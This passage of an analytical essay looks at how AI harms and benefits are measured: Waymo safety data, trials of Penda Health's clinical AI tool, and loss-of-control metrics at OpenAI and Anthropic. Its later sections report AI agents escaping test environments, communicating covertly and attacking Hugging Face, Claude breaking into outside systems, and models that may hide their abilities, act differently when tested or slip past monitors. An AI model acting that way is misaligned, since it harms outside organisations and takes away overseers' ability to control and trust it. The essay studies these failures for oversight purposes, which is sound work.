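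This was also the second freeway suspension of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. Sataua reports that, according to the regulator, the cars kept entering construction zones despite those changes. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in both March and June, so this metric did not reveal the problem.

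Under the oil industry's four-tier system, driving into a closed construction zone is a Tier 3 event, or near miss. California acted on several of these before a Waymo hit a road worker. Near misses lack the human benchmark that makes the crash rate so informative. Human drivers also enter closed construction zones by mistake, but no published figure shows how often per mile. The regulator had good reason to act on a fault that persisted after an attempted repair, but the evidence does not show that Waymo's cars are worse than people at avoiding closures.

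Recalls can also reveal problems that crash data miss. Humanoid Liability reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. Other failures may lead to neither a crash nor a recall. For example, if a Waymo blocked an ambulance, a patient could die from the delay, but the death would not be included in Waymo's crash count.

Waymo could fill part of this gap by publishing how many times per million miles its cars illegally pass school buses, enter road closures and obstruct emergency vehicles. It should be able to count many of these events using the cars' cameras and other sensors, though it may miss those that the software fails to recognise.

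### Why chatbots have no equivalent figure

A mile is a reasonable unit of exposure because every mile carries some risk of a crash, and two drivers on the same street face similar dangers. Chatbot conversations vary far more in risk, from requests for recipes to confessions of suicidal thoughts, so a rate per conversation depends heavily on what people talk about. A company could count only the risky conversations, but it would need a classifier to find them, and because they are rare, many of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms.

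Crashes are also easy to notice. Waymo's cars record the impact, and there is usually damage, a witness or another driver with an insurance claim. Harm from a chatbot often happens after the user has closed the app, and the company may never hear about it. Companies therefore could not report most of it even if the law required it. Existing reporting duties in California and the EU cover only a narrow range of serious incidents.

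The human benchmark is the hardest part to reproduce for a chatbot. Police have recorded crashes for decades, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how often friends, relatives or websites give dangerous advice. It is also unclear what a chatbot replaces. A Waymo passenger would probably have gone by car anyway, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or done nothing. A benchmark is easiest to find where a chatbot helps with work that professionals already document, such as diagnosing and treating patients.

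## Penda Health: measuring benefit to patients in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI tool that checks clinicians' decisions during each visit. In 2025 a study by Penda and OpenAI found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether their patients did better and found no significant difference. Clinical errors are a less direct measure of harm than the injuries counted in Waymo's crash figures, because an error in treatment may not make the patient sicker.

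### How AI Consult works

Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, see most of Penda's patients. The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background as they fill in the medical record. When a clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. The model returns one of three ratings. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a visit for tonsillitis in which the tool flagged signs of anaemia in a blood test, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

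In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Penda audited 100 of that version's answers and found none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the same version and judged that 7.8% of the answers contained potentially harmful advice. Follow-up found no patient who had been hurt by it. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful answers in an audit of 100 is less than 1 in 1,000. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably applied different standards, with Penda's own staff being more lenient.

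### The 2025 study

Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive the new version. In the end, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits from 30 January to 18 April 2025.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. They did not know the study was about an AI tool. The next table covers the main part of the study, from 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

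| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 21.9–40.5% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 1.0–18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.9–24.2% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% | 6.8–18.3% |

The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, but half of all visits still had one.

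Penda's staff also phoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better (95% confidence interval 3.3–4.4%), compared with 4.3% in the other group (3.7–4.9%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The study used random assignment, and its raters did not know which group they were judging, so it had less room for bias than OpenAI's tests of its own models usually do.

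### Training and encouragement

In February, clinicians had the tool and some initial training, but they left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits. The rate was about the same in the comparison group, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't show. From March, managers explained why the tool mattered, experienced colleagues coached others, and Penda showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the comparison group.

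The effect on errors grew too. In February the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3% (95% confidence interval −3.0% to 11.1%) and diagnostic errors by 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%), so it might have had no effect that month. Encouragement may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also sped up the tool and revised its instructions during February. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap.

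Showing clinicians their rates also gave them a target, and they could clear an alert by rewording a note without changing the treatment. Still, the rate did track actual treatment errors, which the physicians found in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment and 34% of those that ended with a green rating.

The tool used GPT-4o throughout, so a written test of the model would have given much the same score in February as in March. Claims of benefit based only on such tests are therefore unreliable. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), models scored higher than clinicians on written health questions and cost less than a five-hundredth as much per answer. This is useful evidence about the answers, but a clinic will gain little if its staff ignore them. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from Penda, writing that model performance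 "is no longer the limiting factor".

### Why fewer errors are a proxy for health

Most of Penda's patients recover whether or not their clinician makes a mistake. Some mistakes cause harm much later. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, may cause a stroke years after the visit but would rarely make someone feel worse within eight days.

The physicians also judged care only from the clinicians' notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. If a clinician always listens to a child's chest but records it only when prompted, the note improves without any change in care. AI graders found a larger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians did, 21.5% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may be responsible, because a language model had already checked the notes that these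 models were grading.

When two physicians read the same notes, they often disagreed about whether there was an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement does not explain the result, because it tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one, but a shared preference for fuller notes could explain it.

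In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues asked health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, to write a plan for each patient and revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. The feedback reduced that share by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

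For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from written records, and found that the feedback reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 points. The physicians who met the same patients found a reduction of less than four points, again not significant. Much of the gap concerned high blood pressure, so the academics may have known more about long-term risks. Or the treating physicians may have known what their patients needed. The researchers did not choose the 59 at random, and the tool and staff differed from Penda's. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a drop in errors found in notes means an equal improvement in care.

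Patients' own reports are also an imperfect measure of benefit. At Penda, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because some had been given the antibiotics they came for.

### How many patients a trial needs

The sample-size formula used earlier for A/B tests also applies to clinics, with one adjustment. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 100 patients of one clinician provide less information than 100 patients of different clinicians. The designers of Penda's later trial allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5:

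patients per group ≈ 1.5 × 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the share of patients whose treatment fails without the tool, assumed to be 2% in the table, and *d* is again the smallest change to be detected.

| Reduction in treatment failures | New failure rate | Patients needed in both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.0% | About 9,400 |
| A quarter | 1.5% | About 38,000 |
| A tenth | 1.8% | About 235,000 |

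By contrast, a few thousand rated visits were enough to detect a 13% fall in treatment errors, which are far more common.

### The randomised trial of 2026

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research.

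Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with about 1%. Kenyan family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in then decided which cases met this definition.

| Result | With AI Consult | Without | Odds ratio, adjusted (95% confidence interval) |
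|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

For rare events, an odds ratio of 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer cases. The adjusted estimate favours the tool, even though treatment failed for slightly more patients in that group, because it accounts for differences between clinics and the groups were unevenly spread across them. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another supplied 90 and 585. But the interval around the estimate includes 1, so the trial did not establish any benefit.

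The tool again improved the notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher with the tool for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever at similar rates. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

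Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If the best estimate is right, Penda would avoid about 2,000 failures in its 400,000 visits a year. The 2025 study had projected 29,000 fewer treatment errors over the same number of visits, so most of the errors prevented would have made no difference within two weeks.

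The trial may have understated what the tool can do. It offered clinicians no added incentives to use AI Consult, and in a sample of 1,000 red alerts, they followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool before and may have remembered what they learned.

By the formula above, a trial would need about 44,000 patients to reliably detect a 23% reduction. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, put the number needed to detect a meaningful difference at about 139,000, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. The team decided not to extend the trial. Mateen is still working to bring the tool to other countries. This is defensible because the tool is so cheap, provided nobody presents it as proven to improve health.

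On 5 August 2026, six weeks after the trial came out, OpenAI Academy's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026) cited the 16% and 13% falls in errors as "showing the promise of AI". The percentages are accurate, but it did not mention the trial, a later test of the same tool that found no significant effect on patients.

### Users' ratings

Few companies, including those that publish accounts of the benefits they provide, as Anthropic does, will run a trial of this size for every product. Asking users is far cheaper, but users who can tell that advice is clear and welcome often cannot tell whether it is right. In the Nigerian study, health workers said that the language model had improved their care in 95% of visits, although physicians who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

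The design of the form can also affect how many errors people report. The Nigerian health workers had to write an explanation whenever they reported an error by the model during a visit, and they did so in only 0.5% of visits. Yet 56% of them said at the end that the model sometimes made errors.

### Self-reported time saved

Organisations often describe the benefit of AI as hours saved. Boston Children's Hospital, for example, reported in June 2026 that its work with OpenAI had helped it reclaim about 60,000 hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s growing healthcare footprint*. Such totals are hard to interpret without knowing how they were measured, because people judge their own speed poorly.

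In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people still misjudge how long tasks take with AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. People can also underestimate the gain, as in another trial where freelance programmers were 56% faster with an AI assistant but estimated a gain of about 35%.

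Time saved can be a misleading measure of benefit, even when it is recorded accurately. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that some time saved has only moved, for example from writing to checking, or to whoever later finds the mistake. In the 2025 Penda study, AI Consult reduced errors but visits took longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, partly because clinicians were dealing with its alerts. Judged by time saved, the tool would have looked like a failure.

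### The price of giving up a product

Economists can also ask people how much they would need to be paid to go without a product. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* applies this method to giving up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for one month. The lab treats the answer as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. This method can measure the value of free products, which revenue figures miss.

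The lab's working paper, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, found that US adults who use these tools asked for an average of $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying the later figure by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. That total depends heavily on a minority who asked for large sums. The median was only $11.40, so the half of users who asked for the least account for under 5% of the total.

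The prices people name for giving up a product also measure what they want, which may differ from what is good for them. Someone dependent on a chatbot may ask for a lot of money to give it up. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the Americans who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but few of them would likely have lowered their price beforehand to account for that benefit. Researchers could check for this by asking the same people to name a price again after a month without the product.

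## OpenAI and Anthropic: counting failures of control inside the laboratory

Penda's researchers could compare rates of treatment failure with and without AI Consult. Nobody can calculate a rate of catastrophes caused by AI agents that people can no longer control, because no such catastrophe has happened. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, largely by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic run large numbers of them in research and testing, sometimes without the safeguards built into the models they sell. In 2026 both companies disclosed that agents being tested had broken into other organisations' computers.

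### What a developer can count

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, even ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, with 95% confidence. The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, but developers replace their models with more capable ones every few months.

Developers can instead count smaller failures and check how well they watch their agents.

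| Quantity | Meaning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incidents | Cases in which an agent acts outside its developer's limits without approval | The company can count only the cases it knows about |
| Near misses | Cases in which a safeguard stops such an action | An overcautious safeguard inflates the count |
| Monitoring coverage | The share of agents' actions that a person or program checks | The check may not recognise a dangerous action |
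| Time to notice | The time from the start of an incident until the company learns of it | Incidents that nobody has noticed are missing |

Refinery operators count near misses for the same reason, but they know much more about how a small failure leads to an explosion. Nobody knows how well minor escapes by AI agents predict a catastrophe. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, whereas a refinery tower doesn't change under inspection. A low count of near misses could therefore mean that agents are safe, or that the tests no longer show how agents behave outside testing.

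### Anthropic's measurements of September 2026

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The three measurements cover how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

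To measure AI's part in the research, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. The next table gives the results and the figures on oversight, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

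| Measurement | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development work that Claude led, August | About 26%, up from under 1% in February | Ratings by Claude |
| Work in which Claude at least collaborated, August | Over 90% | Ratings by Claude |
| Work that Claude did with full autonomy, August | None | Ratings by Claude |
| Agents' decisions that the real-time monitor blocked, August | About 0.002% of more than 1 billion | Automated monitor |
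| Records of agents' work flagged afterwards for a closer look | About 100,000 a week | Automated monitor |
| Flagged records passed to people | About 50 a week | Automated ranking, then human review |

The 26% therefore depends on Claude's rating of its own contribution. A model might overrate its part in a project, or underrate decisions a researcher made in conversation and never wrote down. The rise since February is too large for small rating errors to explain, but the exact level is uncertain. Anthropic could test the ratings by taking a random sample of the tasks and asking the people who did them to rate Claude's contribution too.

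Judging by its block rate, the monitor blocked more than 20,000 decisions in August. Some were probably harmless actions that looked dangerous, so the figure is not a count of near misses. It also leaves out dangerous actions the monitor failed to recognise. If the block rate halved, agents could have become safer or the monitor could have become worse.

People review only the 50 most worrying of the roughly 100,000 records flagged each week. This is a sensible use of their time, but it does not show how many real problems are among the rest. Checking a random sample of the rest would help estimate that number. If people checked 50 and found no real problems, the true share could still be as high as 6%, or about 6,000 records a week. Finding none in a sample of 1,000 would lower that limit to about 300.

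Measuring monitoring coverage accurately also requires a complete list of the company's agents. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report on catastrophic risks disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them. A company that calculates coverage only for the agents connected to its monitor will miss such a case.

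Anthropic compared the computing power used for AI development with that used for safety research during one week, from 13 to 20 July. This measurement does not need a model to judge how a task was done. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs". An outsider could in principle check the total against chip purchases or electricity bills, but someone still has to decide which projects count as safety research. The week may also have been unusual, for instance if a large training run had just ended. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so a small share does not prove that a company neglects safety.

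### The oversight gap

Six months earlier, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had proposed 14 indicators for the same purpose. They define the quantity that matters as the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

If agents write ten times as much code, a laboratory needs more oversight, even if each line is as reliable as before. Automation could give researchers time for this, but their employer may prefer that they spend the time building better models. A company's ability to oversee its agents is therefore a poor measure of how much it oversees them.

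Nobody can measure the gap directly, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track oversight with five indicators used together, which the next table lists.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Effort, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Which important choices people have handed over | Among the easiest to start with |
| Researchers' time | Whether people still spend time checking AI's work | Among the easiest to start with |
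| AI permission lists | Which systems agents can enter or change | Among the easiest to start with |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems work against the people overseeing them | Somewhat more |
| Retrospectives on oversight | How many errors earlier reviews missed | The most |

Anthropic's compute measurement closely matches another of the 14 indicators, and its 26% figure is a direct attempt to measure automation. Its oversight figures mostly describe the monitor's activity, such as blocks and flags. Retrospectives would be more informative about the gap because they estimate what got past the reviewers. Permission lists would show what each agent can do, which coverage figures leave out. In a coverage figure, an agent that can only read public web pages counts the same as one that can change the company's security settings, though a failure by the second could do far more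 damage.

The indicators are also more useful together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, Chan and colleagues would be much more concerned than if only one of these had increased.

They suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially, including subversion incidents and computing power, and perhaps publish only industry totals. That would make companies more willing to report, but customers and investors could not tell which company had the worst record.

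### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that should have stayed in an isolated test environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

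OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate part of the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Even an incident this well documented is hard to reduce to numbers. It could count as one incident, 700 or 1,200. The time taken to notice it also depends on the start date. The agents made contact on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July, but OpenAI's investigation period started on 26 June to include earlier warning signs. The delay was a matter of days if measured from the attack, or more than two weeks if measured from 26 June. A company that wants comparable figures has to decide how to count incidents and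 measure delays before the next incident, when it does not yet know which choice will look better.

Developers could also report the share of incidents they noticed before an outsider did. The Hugging Face incident would count against OpenAI on this measure. But like Meta's proactive rate for hate speech, the measure leaves out whatever nobody found.

### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's account

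On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, a month after eight other states had sued the company over ChatGPT. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the state accuses the company of disclosing only 28 of at least 80 incidents.

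These are allegations, and "admitted" is California's word. The state also complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Without them, outsiders can't tell how many of the 80 incidents were minor, how long a period they cover or how many tests OpenAI ran in that time.

Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI to comment for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* but had no response to report when the article appeared. OpenAI had given its account of the attack in August. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI wrote that it had investigated why its safeguards failed, asked the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and worked with METR and Redwood to assess the agents' behaviour.

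This explanation is relevant but incomplete. Customers were not using the prototype, and few companies have let outsiders examine a failure so quickly. But Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was not a customer either, and a prototype with fewer safeguards needs closer monitoring than a finished product. The explanation does not excuse OpenAI for learning of the attack from Hugging Face.

The 80 incidents are also not comparable with the four that Anthropic has described. In Anthropic's four, Claude gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whereas California's figure may include agents that escaped a test environment and did nothing further.

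### Why a count can rise, and what to divide it by

A company's own total, like the public incident counts, can rise because agents fail more often or do more work, or because someone notices more of their failures. The next table uses invented numbers to show how each could double the count from one quarter to the next.

| | First quarter | More failures | Better detection | More activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
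| Agent runs | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| Failures per million runs | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents recorded | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Only the second column of results reflects badly on the agents' behavior. The third shows that the company's monitoring is working well, and a manager who is punished for that result will learn to monitor less closely. Doubling activity leaves the failure rate unchanged but doubles the number of people who could be hurt.

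Anthropic's count of break-ins depended on which records it searched. In July it scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant records. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

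Anthropic then searched 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic has overlooked a similar break-in, but both searches relied on AI, so both could have missed a kind of failure that Claude does not recognise.

The two searches also produce very different rates. Three incidents in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. The larger denominator overstates exposure because it includes many records of work in which Claude could not reach an outside system. A better denominator for break-ins is the number of runs, or hours, in which an agent had both internet access and the ability to attack other computers. Anthropic would also learn more from separate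 rates for each test environment, because all four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, whose environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

Expressing failures as a rate doesn't correct for the ones monitors miss, whatever the denominator. A company could estimate the share it catches by planting realistic but harmless examples among its records and measuring how many the monitors flag and how long they take. If they flag 40 of 50, the company could divide its count of real failures by 0.8, much as Waymo corrects for crashes that drivers never report to the police. The correction would be too small if real failures are harder to spot than the planted ones.

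The average time to notice an incident can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. Finding an old incident usually raises the average, so the figure can get worse because the company searched more thoroughly. A manager should read it alongside the number of old cases found that quarter.

The incidents did affect decisions. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic added real-time monitoring, more secure test environments and stricter controls on training. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both companies also reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety. Slower training is a real disadvantage for companies competing to release better models. But both slowed down after break-ins at other organisations, and there is no sign that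 either did so because a metric had crossed a preset limit.

### How Anthropic's risk reports reach a verbal rating

Anthropic also publishes reports that sum up the risk of a catastrophe in a word or two. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised the risk rating to "low".

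Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the rating from eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has not found, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some situations is low.
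5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the important ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

To cause a catastrophe, a model would have to be misaligned, capable enough to do great damage, and able to get past the safeguards. The report assesses particular routes to disaster, lists its limitations and gives an overall judgement. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer.

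Anthropic supports the third claim, "very unlikely", with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends heavily on whether the evidence for each is independent.

As an invented example, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of severe misalignment, and each argument cuts the odds to a third of what they were. Four independent arguments would reduce the probability to about 1%. If all four shared the same blind spot, they would be worth little more than one, and the probability would be about 25%. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought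 the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

No single measurement led Anthropic to change the rating to "low". Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the new rating appears to reflect greater caution about what the evidence might have missed. The limitations listed in the report support this interpretation. Models might conceal stronger abilities than Anthropic believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or change suddenly as they grow. The caution is reasonable, but it makes the trend hard to interpret, because the new rating could mean that the models have become more dangerous or that Anthropic has become more cautious in judging them.

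### METR's review of the rating

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. This reassurance is fragile because developers are working to remove those limits.

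Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

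A reader who sees only the rating would conclude that METR had confirmed it. The criticism of the method matters more to a manager deciding whether to release the next model, because the same method may have to support a rating for a model whose abilities are no longer limited enough to keep the risk low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's assessment of AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for such research, and the threshold is useful only if people can agree on whether a model has passed it.

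### Evaluators' access and control over redactions

The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers can see and what they may publish. METR's terms have varied between projects.

| METR's work | What it could examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment rating, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact or block the review. It did neither |
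| Assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' work, within a scope agreed with the company | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR could describe the scope and terms |

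On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR that gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from other organisations, and wants them to check its safety practices, report incidents and track measurements like those it published in September.

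METR could publish its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

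Financial auditors also work from confidential records, but they check those records against settled accounting rules. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that no such rules exist for loss of control and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify. Evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators.

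In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that the arrangement can work, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to decline the work under the standards for financial auditors.

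METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that it is willing to displease the company, but they do not resolve the concern about access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that, while drafting and negotiating redactions with OpenAI, they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their choices, though they stand by their conclusions. A law guaranteeing evaluators access would remove much of that pressure, and an independent referee could decide whether each redaction protects a trade secret or only spares the company embarrassment.

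## Anthropic's Public Benefit Report: a company's account of its own benefit to humanity

Anthropic has let METR examine its claims about catastrophic risk. Outsiders give much less scrutiny to its claims about the good it does, although US law requires the company to pursue a public benefit as well as profit. In 2026 Anthropic published a report on its benefit to humanity and, separately, a prospectus for investors. Its shares began trading on 19 November. McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics thought the listing would test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success.

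### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter must name at least one public benefit. That benefit must be a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than the company's stockholders. The directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Delaware's General Corporation Law does not specify how much weight each should get.

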